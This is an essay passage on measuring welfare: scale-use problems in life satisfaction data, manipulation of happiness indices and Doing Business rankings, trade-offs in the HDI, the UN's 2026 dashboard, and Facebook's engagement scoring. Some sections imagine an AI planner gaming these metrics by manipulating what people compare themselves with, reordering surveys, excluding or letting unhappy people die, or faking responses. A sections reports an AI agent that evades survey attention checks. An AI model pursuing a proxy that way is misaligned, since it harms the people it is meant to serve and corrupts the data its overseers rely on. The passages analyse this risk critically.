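Even without that pressure, critics doubt that the scores measure what they seem to, partly because people adapt. They get used to promotions and to much of a pay rise, and their satisfaction drifts back towards its old level. If they got used to everything, no policy could change it for long. HM Treasury replies that adaptation is only partial. Studies that follow the same people for years find that they don't get used to unemployment, noise or disagreeable working conditions, and that the benefits of volunteering and of a stable partnership also last. Officials can therefore measure how long each gain lasts, as in the example of the two programmes, whose gains shrink within a year.

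This reply assumes that a change in score reflects a change in satisfaction, but a score can also drift back because the person has begun to use the scale differently. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of someone who rates her life 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that convinces her life can be far better than she had imagined. By her new standard she is at 8 out of 50. Her life is no worse, but the scale still stops at 10, so her score falls. In survey data, this change of standards can look exactly like adaptation.

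People may also use the scale differently from one another. Suppose that each person's answer follows the rule

answer = a + b × true satisfaction.

Here a measures how high a person places all their answers, and b measures how widely they spread them. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, estimate both numbers with calibration questions, which everyone would answer identically if they all used the scale the same way. For instance, respondents could rate the darkness of the same grey square. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. So if older people rate everything higher than younger people do, their higher reported satisfaction may reflect only that habit.

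The problem is worse for a league table of towns or countries than for the Treasury's method. In a randomized trial, the two groups have the same a on average, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's score from the other's. This fails if the policy itself changes a, for example by lowering people's expectations. The spread, b, does not cancel in either case, so a policy for people who spread their answers widely will look better than an equally good policy for people who stay near the middle of the scale.

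Some people use only a few round values on the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this, and that this habit has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income on satisfaction. If so, the Treasury's higher estimate is too high, because the calculation divides by that effect. Raising the income coefficient from 1.96 to 2.5 would reduce the estimate from £15,649 to about £12,300.

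### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in 2019. Answers to the life satisfaction question are ordinal, so they rank states without showing how far apart they are. A move from 7 to 8 is an improvement, but it may be larger or smaller than a move from 3 to 4. Anyone who averages the answers assumes that the steps are equal.

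For example, suppose everyone in town A answers 6, while in town B half the people answer 3 and half answer 8, for an average of 5.5. Town A seems more satisfied. Now suppose the steps between 3 and 6 are smaller than they look and those between 6 and 8 are larger, so that an answer of 6 corresponds to a true value of 5, while 3 and 8 are accurate. Town A's average falls to 5 and B's stays at 5.5, so the ranking reverses even though nobody changed their answer.

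Bond and Lang showed that stretching some steps on the scale and shrinking others can reverse virtually any finding from such data, unless researchers make further assumptions. This alone can't put town B ahead of town A if A has a smaller share of people at or below every point on the scale. But Bond and Lang also pointed out that two people who both answer 7 may not be equally satisfied, and in principle these hidden differences could overturn even that ranking.

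Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they revised in 2026, tested how often this matters in practice. They needed a measure of how unequal the steps are, and used

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation.

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In the two-town example, C is about 0.10.

They then asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life satisfaction question and to show, by moving sliders along a line, how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among those who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average C was about 0.17. More than a third said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave broadly similar results. The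 reversal in the example therefore requires less distortion than the average respondent reported. However, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the distortions followed no common pattern, so they should partly cancel out when many people's answers are averaged.

They also re-ran the analyses in 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, which contain 28,522 estimates. If any stretching is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction appears to lower it. With a realistic C, the share falls to about 25%. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers did not discuss. Realistic stretching reversed almost none of the estimates that the papers based their conclusions on and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. They found nearly the same results when people rated their satisfaction on a continuous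 scale, so differences in satisfaction among people who give the same answer seem to be a minor problem.

The sizes of effects are much less certain than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that the effect of unemployment relative to that of income varies substantially even under mild stretching. This is a serious problem for the WELLBY because the Treasury's higher estimate depends on the effect of income, and the choice between two policies often depends on which has the larger effect. Life satisfaction data are good evidence that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but weaker evidence that avoiding a year of it is worth £5,980, the figure the Treasury's method gives.

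### Frey, Stutzer and Gallus on happiness as an official goal

All these replies assume that people answer honestly and that governments want to know the truth. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who helped establish happiness research in economics, argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* that neither assumption would hold once a government made a happiness index its goal. Frey later developed the argument with the economist Jana Gallus.

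Frey and Stutzer argue that people now gain nothing by misreporting their satisfaction, because nothing depends on their answers. If the government promised to raise the average, its supporters would have a reason to exaggerate their happiness and its opponents to understate theirs. People in a region that hoped for more money could claim to be unhappy. The government would want to show success, and could choose the most flattering of several indices, reword the questions or leave out unhappy groups. Governments already manipulate figures that are easier to check, as the Chinese growth statistics show. Frey and Stutzer would rather improve the procedures through which citizens make political decisions than have officials maximize a score.

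If they are right, the existing evidence that life satisfaction scores are valid is not very reassuring, because nearly all of it comes from surveys in which nobody had a reason to lie. Goodhart originally made the same point about statistical regularities.

The argument about citizens is weaker than the argument about governments. The British survey covers more than 300,000 adults a year, so someone who answers 0 instead of 8 lowers the national average by less than 0.00003 points. A selfish person has no reason to lie, though an angry one might do it anyway, since they lose nothing by it. Lying could have a much larger effect in a small population. Suppose a town's grant depended on interviews with 100 residents. If 20 of them agreed to answer 0 instead of 8, they could lower the town's average by 1.6 points.

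One reason the Treasury gives for using life satisfaction data is that people asked what they would pay for a policy may guess the purpose of the question and adjust their answers strategically. The life satisfaction question avoids this because it doesn't mention any policy. That protection would weaken if everyone knew that the government had staked its reputation on the result.

British universities have had a similar problem with student satisfaction. Final-year students rate their courses in a national survey, and newspapers use the results to rank universities. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University telling psychology students to inflate their ratings, warning that a poor result would make the students' degrees worth less to employers. The funding council removed the department's results from that year's survey. Frey and Stutzer treat citizens and officials as separate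 sources of distortion, but at Kingston students and staff shared an interest in a high score.

Governments also have a motive to raise reported wellbeing. In the *2026 UK Wellbeing Report*, Cotofan, Layard and colleagues (2026) compared British regions over time and found that higher wellbeing went with stronger support for the governing party and a larger share of the vote. Wellbeing typically mattered at least as much as household income and unemployment. Satisfied people may reward the government, but people may also report more satisfaction because the party they like is in power, in which case the scores already partly reflect political feeling.

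### Bhutan and the United Arab Emirates

Bhutan has made the most formal commitment to happiness. Its constitution of 2008 requires the state to promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, an idea that its king had put forward in the 1970s. Despite the name, the official index is mostly not about feelings. It combines 33 indicators in nine areas, including health, education, use of time and culture, and life satisfaction is only one of them. A person counts as happy if they have enough of about two-thirds of the indicators, after weighting. The index is then

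share of people who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × average share of the indicators in which they have enough).

In 2022, 48.1% of Bhutanese counted as happy, and the other 51.9% had enough in about 58% of the indicators on average. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index was therefore 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.58, or about 0.78, up from 0.743 in 2010.

A research centre with close ties to Bhutan's government designs the survey and sets the thresholds for having enough, so the government could influence the result, though there is no public evidence that it has. The index also covers only people who live in Bhutan. Around 1990, long before the index existed, the government drove out roughly 100,000 people from the Nepali-speaking minority. The government can't have done this to raise the score, but the score leaves out the suffering of the people expelled.

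The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016 and aimed to be among the world's happiest countries by 2021. It ranked 28th in the World Happiness Report in 2016 and was still outside the top twenty in 2021. The polling company Gallup collects the data for that ranking, so the government could not alter the figures itself. If it tried to manipulate them in other ways, it had little success.

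Even so, the score depends heavily on who is interviewed. Most residents of the Emirates are foreign workers, and Gallup interviews only those who are Arab or can answer in Arabic or English, which leaves out many labourers from South Asia. Foreigners who lose their jobs must generally find new ones or leave, so the country has very few long-term unemployed people, who are among the least satisfied people in Britain. These rules serve other purposes, but a government that wanted a higher score might have chosen the same ones.

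There is very little direct evidence that governments manipulate happiness indexes, possibly because little has depended on them. No Bhutanese or Emirati official is known to have won or lost a post because of a satisfaction score, whereas Chinese officials at least believed that growth figures affected their careers.

Manipulation would also be hard to detect. Economists exposed inflated GDP by comparing it with tax receipts and night-time lights, but there is no similar physical evidence for life satisfaction. Measures based on what people write online might provide an independent check. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares an online index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries and finds that their rankings of countries agree only modestly. The online index includes signs of depression and anxiety, so the two partly measure different things, and a gap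 between them would not prove manipulation.

### Raising the score without improving lives

An AI planner told to maximize average life satisfaction would have many of the same options as a dishonest government, and could search them far more thoroughly. One option is to change what people compare themselves with. In 2001, Norwegians gained easy online access to one another's tax records. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that this access widened the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer people by 21%, though their incomes had not changed. A planner could try the reverse by hiding from poorer people how others live, or it could persuade everyone that their lives could easily be much worse. An AI system that talked with millions of people every day could do this more cheaply and less visibly than a propaganda ministry.

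A hedonist would welcome this if poorer people felt better because they knew less about the rich. But the survey would record the same rise if they gave a higher number without feeling any better.

The planner could also raise the score by changing the questionnaire. The economist Angus Deaton studied a Gallup survey that interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day through the financial crisis of 2008. He found that people rated their lives lower when the interviewer had just asked them about politics, and that this lowered ratings far more than the crisis itself did. The planner could therefore raise reported satisfaction by moving the political questions to the end. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) reports that Deaton accepts that such measures reveal differences between people's circumstances, but warns that they have "a long way to go" as monitors of the economy over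 time. People's moods also vary with weekends and holidays, so a planner could test thousands of combinations of interview dates and question orders and keep the one that produces the highest score.

An AI told to raise reported life satisfaction might not need human respondents. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes online surveys. It takes on a persona with a given age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers and writes in a style that matches that education. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses, which cost about five cents each, to any of seven national polls from before the 2024 American presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead.

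Real respondents also use AI to answer surveys. When the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero questioned members of an online research panel, about a third said they had used AI tools to help with open-ended survey questions. This is less of a threat to questions answered with a single number, but it shows that an answer from a real person's account may still come from AI.

A few fake survey answers could create an apparent gain in life satisfaction worth a lot of money. If 1,000 real people average 7.0 and someone adds 50 fake answers of 10, the average rises to 7.14. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that looks like a gain of nearly £1,900 for every person the survey represents. Britain's official survey is harder to attack because statisticians choose the addresses and interviewers speak to the people who live there. Online panels are easier to attack because anyone can volunteer. Benjamin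 and colleagues recruited their participants online, as did Kaiser and Lepinteur. Nothing suggests that AI agents contaminated their data, but Westwood's results mean that attention checks can no longer rule this out.

A different weakness of official surveys is that many people refuse to take part. In 2023, fewer than one in five households approached for Britain's Labour Force Survey, which supplies much of the data on life satisfaction, gave an interview. Suppose 900 people in a population of 1,000 would answer 8 and the other 100 would answer 3, for a true average of 7.5. If interviewers gave up on half of the unhappy people after one unanswered call, the measured average would be 7.74.

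A more drastic planner could remove unhappy people from the surveyed population. The British survey doesn't cover prisons or care homes, so moving a lonely old man whose score is 3 into a care home would raise the national average even if he was more miserable there. Encouraging dissatisfied people to emigrate or letting them die would also raise the average.

Counting total WELLBYs instead of the average would remove some of these incentives, because the total would lose the WELLBYs of anyone who left or died. But the planner would then need to know which life satisfaction score is no better than death, so that it could count lives above that score as gains and lives below it as losses. The Treasury assumes the score is 1 and uses it only to set a price, while the small British sample put it at about 2. If someone's life satisfaction was 1.5, a planner that maximized the total would have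 a reason to keep them alive under the Treasury's figure and a reason to end their life under the sample's.

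## Capability measures: the Human Development Index and the UN's 2026 dashboard

People who have never expected much can be satisfied with very little. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, thought this made satisfaction a poor guide to how well their lives go. A woman who has learned to want nothing beyond housework may give her life a high score, but that doesn't show she has had many other options. Sen also objected to judging lives by income, because people differ in what they can do with it. A man who can't walk needs more money to get around town than someone who can.

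Sen proposed an alternative, the capability approach, in a lecture in 1979. It starts from what he called functionings, the things people do and are, such as taking part in local politics or being well nourished. A person's capabilities are the functionings they could achieve if they chose to. His best-known example compares someone who is starving with someone who is fasting. Both are hungry, so they have the same functioning, but only the person who is fasting could eat. The approach resembles an objective list theory because an opportunity can matter even to someone who has never wanted it, but it gives more weight to choice. Sen refused to draw up a fixed list of capabilities because he thought each society should decide by public debate which ones matter most.

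### How the Human Development Index works

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist, wanted a number that could compete with GDP, and in 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published the first Human Development Index (HDI). Sen helped design it, although he thought a single number was too crude. Haq persuaded him that only a number as crude as GDP would distract politicians from GDP.

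The HDI is a composite index, meaning that a formula combines several indicators into one number. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe it as a measure of achievements and each of its parts as a proxy for capabilities. Statisticians can count the years children spend in school, but they can't easily observe what those children could have done instead. They would also record someone who has no food and someone who chooses to fast in the same way.

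To build the index, UNDP first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, using these bounds:

| Indicator | Scores 0 at | Scores 1 at |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling, for children | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

The scales for life expectancy and schooling are straight lines, so a life expectancy of 60 scores (60 − 20) / (85 − 20), or about 0.62. UNDP averages the two schooling scores to get one education index. For income it uses logarithms, because an extra dollar does less to expand people's capabilities when they already have many:

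income index = log(income / 100) / log(75,000 / 100).

The last step is to take the geometric mean of the three results:

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3).

In 2023, Benin, in West Africa, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 10.4 expected and 3.2 mean years of schooling, and an income of $3,806 per person. Its health, education and income indices were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which gives an HDI of 0.515. UNDP classifies this as "low human development". The medium category begins at 0.550, high at 0.700 and very high at 0.800.

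These bounds still seem to be in use. Applying them to the figures for India in Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives a score within 0.001 of the country's score in the December 2026 edition, a gap that rounding can explain.

Until 2010 UNDP used an ordinary average, which allowed a high score in one area to make up for a very low score in another. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would have had an HDI of 0.70 under the old method. Under the new method it gets 0.62, and a country with a zero in any area would get zero overall.

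### The price of a year of life

Any formula that combines health with income puts a price on health, even if its designers never chose one. In the HDI, an extra year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1 / (L − 20), where L is life expectancy. Extra income has the same effect on the HDI if it raises the income index by the same fraction. For a country with an income of Y per person, this takes

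extra income = Y × [(Y / 100)^(1 / (L − 20)) − 1].

The formula gives very different prices in a poor country and a rich one:

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60 | 82 |
| Income per person | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Income that counts the same as one more year of life | $59 | $5,270 |
| As a share of income | 5.9% | 10.5% |

If a new mine raised incomes in the poor country by $65 per person but its pollution cut life expectancy by a year, the country's HDI would go up.

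Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, pointed out this problem soon after UNDP changed the formula. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated that the new index valued a year of life at about $9,000 in the richest countries and at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. The richest country's income was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but the index valued a year of life there at over 17,000 times as much. Ravallion warned that a poor country's HDI could improve while its health system collapsed, if its economy grew a little.

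The figure for Zimbabwe was so low because the country's income, about $176 per person, was barely above $163, then the bottom of the income scale. Its income index was close to zero, so a small rise in income increased the index by a large percentage. UNDP has since lowered the bottom of the scale to $100. With that change, the implied value of a year of life for a country in Zimbabwe's position would be about $3.70, which is less absurd but still only about 2% of income per person.

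Schooling has the opposite problem. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Benin's figures show how large these values can be:

| Change in Benin | Rise in HDI | Income per person with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of life expectancy | 0.8% | $355 |
| One more expected year of schooling | 2.3% | $1,110 |
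| One more mean year of schooling | 2.7% | $1,370 |

In the HDI, an extra expected year of schooling counts as much as a 29% rise in everyone's income, and three times as much as an extra year of life. Economists usually estimate that a year of school raises a worker's later earnings by about 10%. School has other benefits, but nobody at UNDP had argued that they were large enough to justify either weight.

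### Replies to Ravallion

Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the 2010 report, replied that the HDI measures capabilities rather than welfare in dollars, so its implied prices are irrelevant and calculating them is a mistake. But he also defended the new formula by arguing that the old one had assumed constant trade-offs between health, schooling and income. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) answered that these two arguments conflict, because if a bad trade-off was a reason to replace the old formula, then trade-offs must matter in the new one.

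Zambrano (2017) offers a better defence in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*. Ravallion had suggested a different index, which transforms each component separately and then adds the results. Zambrano agrees that the trade-offs in Ravallion's index are clearly more sensible than the HDI's, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traces both faults to particular assumptions in the two formulas and shows how to build an index without them.

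Both can be right, because a ranking and a trade-off are different uses of the same formula. People in rich countries mostly live longer and get more schooling, so almost any reasonable weights will put Norway above Benin. The weights matter much more to a government choosing between a clinic and a road. Rodríguez's reply may be adequate for a number that UNDP merely publishes each year, but it fails once someone tries to maximize that number, because an optimizer would act on the prices he called irrelevant.

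UNDP itself admitted in its 1991 report that there was "some way to go" before anyone could confidently base key policy decisions on the HDI (quoted in Sagar and Najam 1998).

### Do governments try to raise their HDI?

Governments notice the results. In the edition of 1 December 2026, India reached the high category for the first time, with a score of exactly 0.700. Its health minister welcomed this as progress towards the prime minister's vision of a developed India, according to Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026). About a tenth of a year less expected schooling would probably have lowered India's score to 0.699 and kept it in the medium category. China entered the very high category in the same edition with a score of 0.813, as Shang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua.

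But there is little evidence that any government has distorted its policies or data to raise its HDI, perhaps because neither money nor careers depend directly on the score. Similar statistics become less reliable when money depends on them. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman compared official statistics from several African countries with independent household surveys. They found that reported school enrolment diverged from the survey estimates after governments began to pay schools per pupil, and that governments overstated vaccination rates when an aid programme rewarded higher rates. Enrolment determines expected years of schooling, which is part of the HDI, so the HDI might also become less reliable if money depended on it.

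### Doing Business: a composite index under pressure

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows what can happen when governments make a composite index their target. Like the HDI, it combined several equally weighted indicators into a published league table, but governments tried much harder to improve their position in it. Because it measured business regulation, not welfare, it can't show how people's lives change when a government pursues a welfare index.

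The Bank published the first Doing Business report in 2003 and added an overall ranking of countries in 2005. The last edition covered 190 economies. The Bank's staff asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how many steps and days, and how much money, an imaginary company would need to register, get a building permit, enforce a contract and so on. They turned the answers into scores on ten topics and averaged them. The scores mostly measured how much regulation burdened a business, and much less how it benefited workers or neighbours. For example, a country scored better if it taxed companies less, up to a point, whatever the taxes paid for.

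Some leaders set explicit targets for their country's rank. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia reached 28th in the last edition. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and it climbed from 142nd place in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. The Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities could raise the country's score substantially. After both cities simplified their building permits, India rose from 181st to 52nd on that topic in a single year, though builders elsewhere in the country might have noticed no difference.

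The reforms were often real, and faster permits help builders. But the Bank mostly measured what the rules required. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the ranking's data with surveys in which managers reported how long they had actually waited for permits, licences and imports, and found that the official times were a poor guide to the actual waits. In countries with strict rules and weak enforcement, many firms made private deals with officials instead of following the rules. A government could therefore shorten the legal procedure and rise in the ranking without changing how firms got their permits.

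A country's rank could also change without any action on its part. In 2018 Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa calculated that changes in the World Bank's method, rather than reforms, explained most of India's rise from 130th to 100th place the year before.

The worst distortion came from inside the Bank. In August 2020 it suspended the ranking after finding irregularities in the data, and its board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the firm's report, which the Bank released in September 2021, staff preparing the 2018 edition found that China would fall from 78th place to 85th. China's government had complained about its position, and the Bank's leaders were then asking member countries, including China, for more capital. To improve the result, senior staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, or counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai. In the end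 they changed some of China's answers, and it stayed at 78th. For the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries.

The report said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressured staff over China. She denied it, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her in her job. The Bank ended the ranking on the day it released the findings.

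Unlike the Chinese provincial officials, who inflated the GDP figures used to judge them, the World Bank altered scores it gave to countries, because it wanted something from one of them. Having an outside organization do the scoring therefore protects against manipulation only if that organization has nothing to gain from the result. In 2024 the Bank started a replacement, Business Ready, which also surveys firms directly. Its first edition gave separate scores for regulation, public services and efficiency instead of one overall ranking.

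### The UN's 31 indicators

A UN expert group had to make a similar choice about welfare. In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. The Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, who published *Counting What Counts* on 7 May 2026. It proposes a dashboard, which reports indicators side by side without combining them. The 31 indicators, nearly half of which come from the UN's existing development goals, fall into four groups.

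| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflicts; discrimination and harassment; violence against women by partners; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current wellbeing (14) | Household disposable income; underused labour; time spent on unpaid care and housework; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
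| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality; poverty; women's pay relative to men's; rural access to roads; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital, such as buildings and machines; young people without work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; natural assets |

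The dashboard covers much that the HDI leaves out, including how many years people live in good health and what pupils can do, where the HDI counts only years of life and schooling. Some of it is not ready to use, since many countries don't run the necessary surveys and the figures for several indicators are two to four years old. The group also warns that its human rights indicators give only a partial view, because no metric can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances, and that countries need strong institutions to guard against them.

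The group chose a dashboard partly because states asked for indicators, and partly because a dashboard shows where a country is doing well or badly, so that officials know what to work on. It admits that if health improves while inequality gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. GDP is easier to use because it is one number.

The group also wanted to publish a few headline numbers alongside GDP, but its members could not agree on any. A headline number needs weights, and they found no accepted way to choose them. They call the HDI's equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Weights derived from statistical patterns in the data hide the value judgments, weights chosen by expert panels depend on who is on the panel, and people's own preferences are hard to measure.

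The report does describe two possible headline numbers. One adjusts household income for inequality, relative to the world median in a fixed year. A simple version would be

adjusted income = income × (1 − G) / (1 − G₀),

where G is the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and G₀ is its reference value. If G₀ were 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.50 would score $15,625. The other option starts from this adjusted income and reduces it further when health, the environment or something else falls below a benchmark, such as the median country. That would stop a government from making up for bad air with a little more output at no penalty. But if only shortfalls count, a country just above the benchmark gains nothing by making its people healthier.

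Governments are now negotiating over what to do with the report. According to the United Nations (2026), they broadly welcomed it in May, though many worried about missing data and the cost of collecting more. Spain then gathered more than 160 submissions and in September circulated a paper with the main elements of a possible agreement. Some states still want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

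### An optimizer told to raise the HDI

Until states agree on another measure, the HDI remains the best-known alternative to GDP. An AI planner could adopt it as a target now because its formula is public and complete. Its clear advantage over life satisfaction is that the planner couldn't raise it by lowering people's expectations or rewording a questionnaire, because it measures things like life expectancy rather than how people rate their lives.

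In a poor country, such a planner would probably do a lot of good at first. Preventing a baby's death adds more to life expectancy than preventing an old man's, and vaccines and mosquito nets are cheap. But the planner would favour school enrolment even more. Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school would complete if today's enrolment rates lasted, so the figure rises as soon as more children enrol. Mean years of schooling, which cover adults over 25, take decades to change.

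Raising expected schooling in Benin from 10.4 to 13.6 years would be enough to move the country from the low category to the medium one, with no change in health or income. The children would not have to learn anything, because a pupil who repeats a year counts as enrolled just like one who moves up. The planner would therefore have no reason to pay for good teachers if children stayed enrolled in crowded classrooms with bad ones. It would also accept a fall of two and a half years in Benin's life expectancy in exchange for one more expected year of school.

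The planner would behave differently in the richest countries, because UNDP doesn't count income above $75,000 per person. Nine countries exceeded that level in 2023. A planner in one of them would give up any amount of income above the limit to extend the average life by a day.

Everywhere, it would ignore who received the gains. The income index takes the logarithm of the country's average income, not of each person's, so another $1,000 for a millionaire counts as much as another $1,000 for a farm labourer. UNDP publishes a separate version that corrects for this. It reduces each of the three indices by a measure of inequality,

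A = 1 − (geometric mean / ordinary mean).

If one person earns $1,000 and another earns $9,000, the geometric mean is $3,000 and the ordinary mean is $5,000, so the inequality measure A is 0.4 and the income index falls by 40%. Open Magazine reports that corrections of this kind reduce India's HDI by 30%. These corrections don't show whether the people with the lowest incomes also have the shortest lives and the least schooling.

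The planner would also ignore pain, loneliness and political freedom, along with any damage to nature that didn't shorten lives or reduce income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a separate index of people's relationship with nature. Countries with low HDIs score 0.62 on it and countries with very high HDIs score 0.61, so a high HDI doesn't show that a country has looked after its forests and rivers.

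The planner could also raise achievements by taking choices away. It could ban alcohol, motorcycles and mountaineering to lengthen lives, and make everyone stay in education until their mid-twenties. The HDI would rise even though people would have fewer of the capabilities that Sen wanted governments to expand.

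## Revealed preference: Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" and engagement ranking

A planner that takes choices away to raise an index throws out useful information, because choices show what people want. Economists have long used them to measure welfare. If Anna pays £3 for a coffee, it must be worth at least £3 to her, since she could have spent the money on something else. If she would have paid up to £5, she is £2 better off, which economists call her consumer surplus. Adding up every buyer's surplus gives an estimate of how much the product benefits its customers. Preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences, while stated preferences are what people say they want when asked.

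This method needs no survey scale and no committee to decide what a year of schooling is worth. But Anna's choice is good evidence of welfare only if she knows what she is buying and wants it on reflection, rather than giving in to an impulse she will regret. Her purchase also must not harm anyone else, and other people's purchases must not pressure her to buy. For example, a family may buy a huge car only because everyone else's huge cars make a small one feel dangerous. Each buyer is acting sensibly, but they might all prefer a town where nobody had a huge car.

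Social networks make the same inference from attention instead of money. If a user watches a video to the end, the software treats this as a sign that she wants more like it. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how YouTube switched its main target from clicks to viewing time around 2011 and 2012, when it was also trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Other platforms came to rely on similar signals. Behavioural data is far more plentiful than ratings, avoids the ambiguity of rating scales and records what users do rather than what they say.

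Engagement means comments, shares, viewing time and similar signals. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe ranking posts by predicted engagement as optimizing for revealed preferences. But a click is weaker evidence of preference than a purchase is, because it costs no money and takes less thought.

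### How Facebook scored a meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the personalized list of posts that users scroll through. Research had suggested that people benefit from interacting with friends online, while passive scrolling can make them envious. Zuckerberg therefore changed the product teams' goal from showing relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions." He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

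The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz, describes internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them, so it seemed possible to serve users and the business with the same measure.

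That measure was several steps away from wellbeing, as Stray (2020) reconstructs in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. Facebook aimed to improve wellbeing and used interaction with friends as a proxy for it. Zuckerberg told investors that the company would survey a panel of thousands of users and count the interactions they reported as meaningful. Because no company can survey its users about every post, the software had to predict which posts would produce such interactions.

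Facebook measured its success internally with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. The table applies these points to two invented posts.

| Action | Points each | Photo of a new baby | Insulting political joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 30 | 60 |
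| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| Reshares with text | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total actions** | | **235** | **200** |
| **Total points** | | **500** | **2,340** |

More people responded to the photo, but the joke earned nearly five times as many points. Two people trading insults under the joke could have written all 50 comments, which were worth 1,500 points. Facebook also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The photo would need a multiplier nearly five times the joke's to match its score.

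A feed has to rank posts before people respond to them, so a system of this kind works with probabilities. In simplified form,

score of a post = sum over all actions of (points for the action × probability of the action).

A 10% chance of a significant comment adds three points to a post's score, three times as much as a certain like.

### Angrier posts

The change did what the business needed. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also benefited, because they found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

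But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company found that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshared posts, which the new formula rewarded heavily. They concluded that the formula was making angry posts more prominent.

Publishers and politicians also adapted. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive material was doing best. One of his examples was BuzzFeed's list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new formula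 had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

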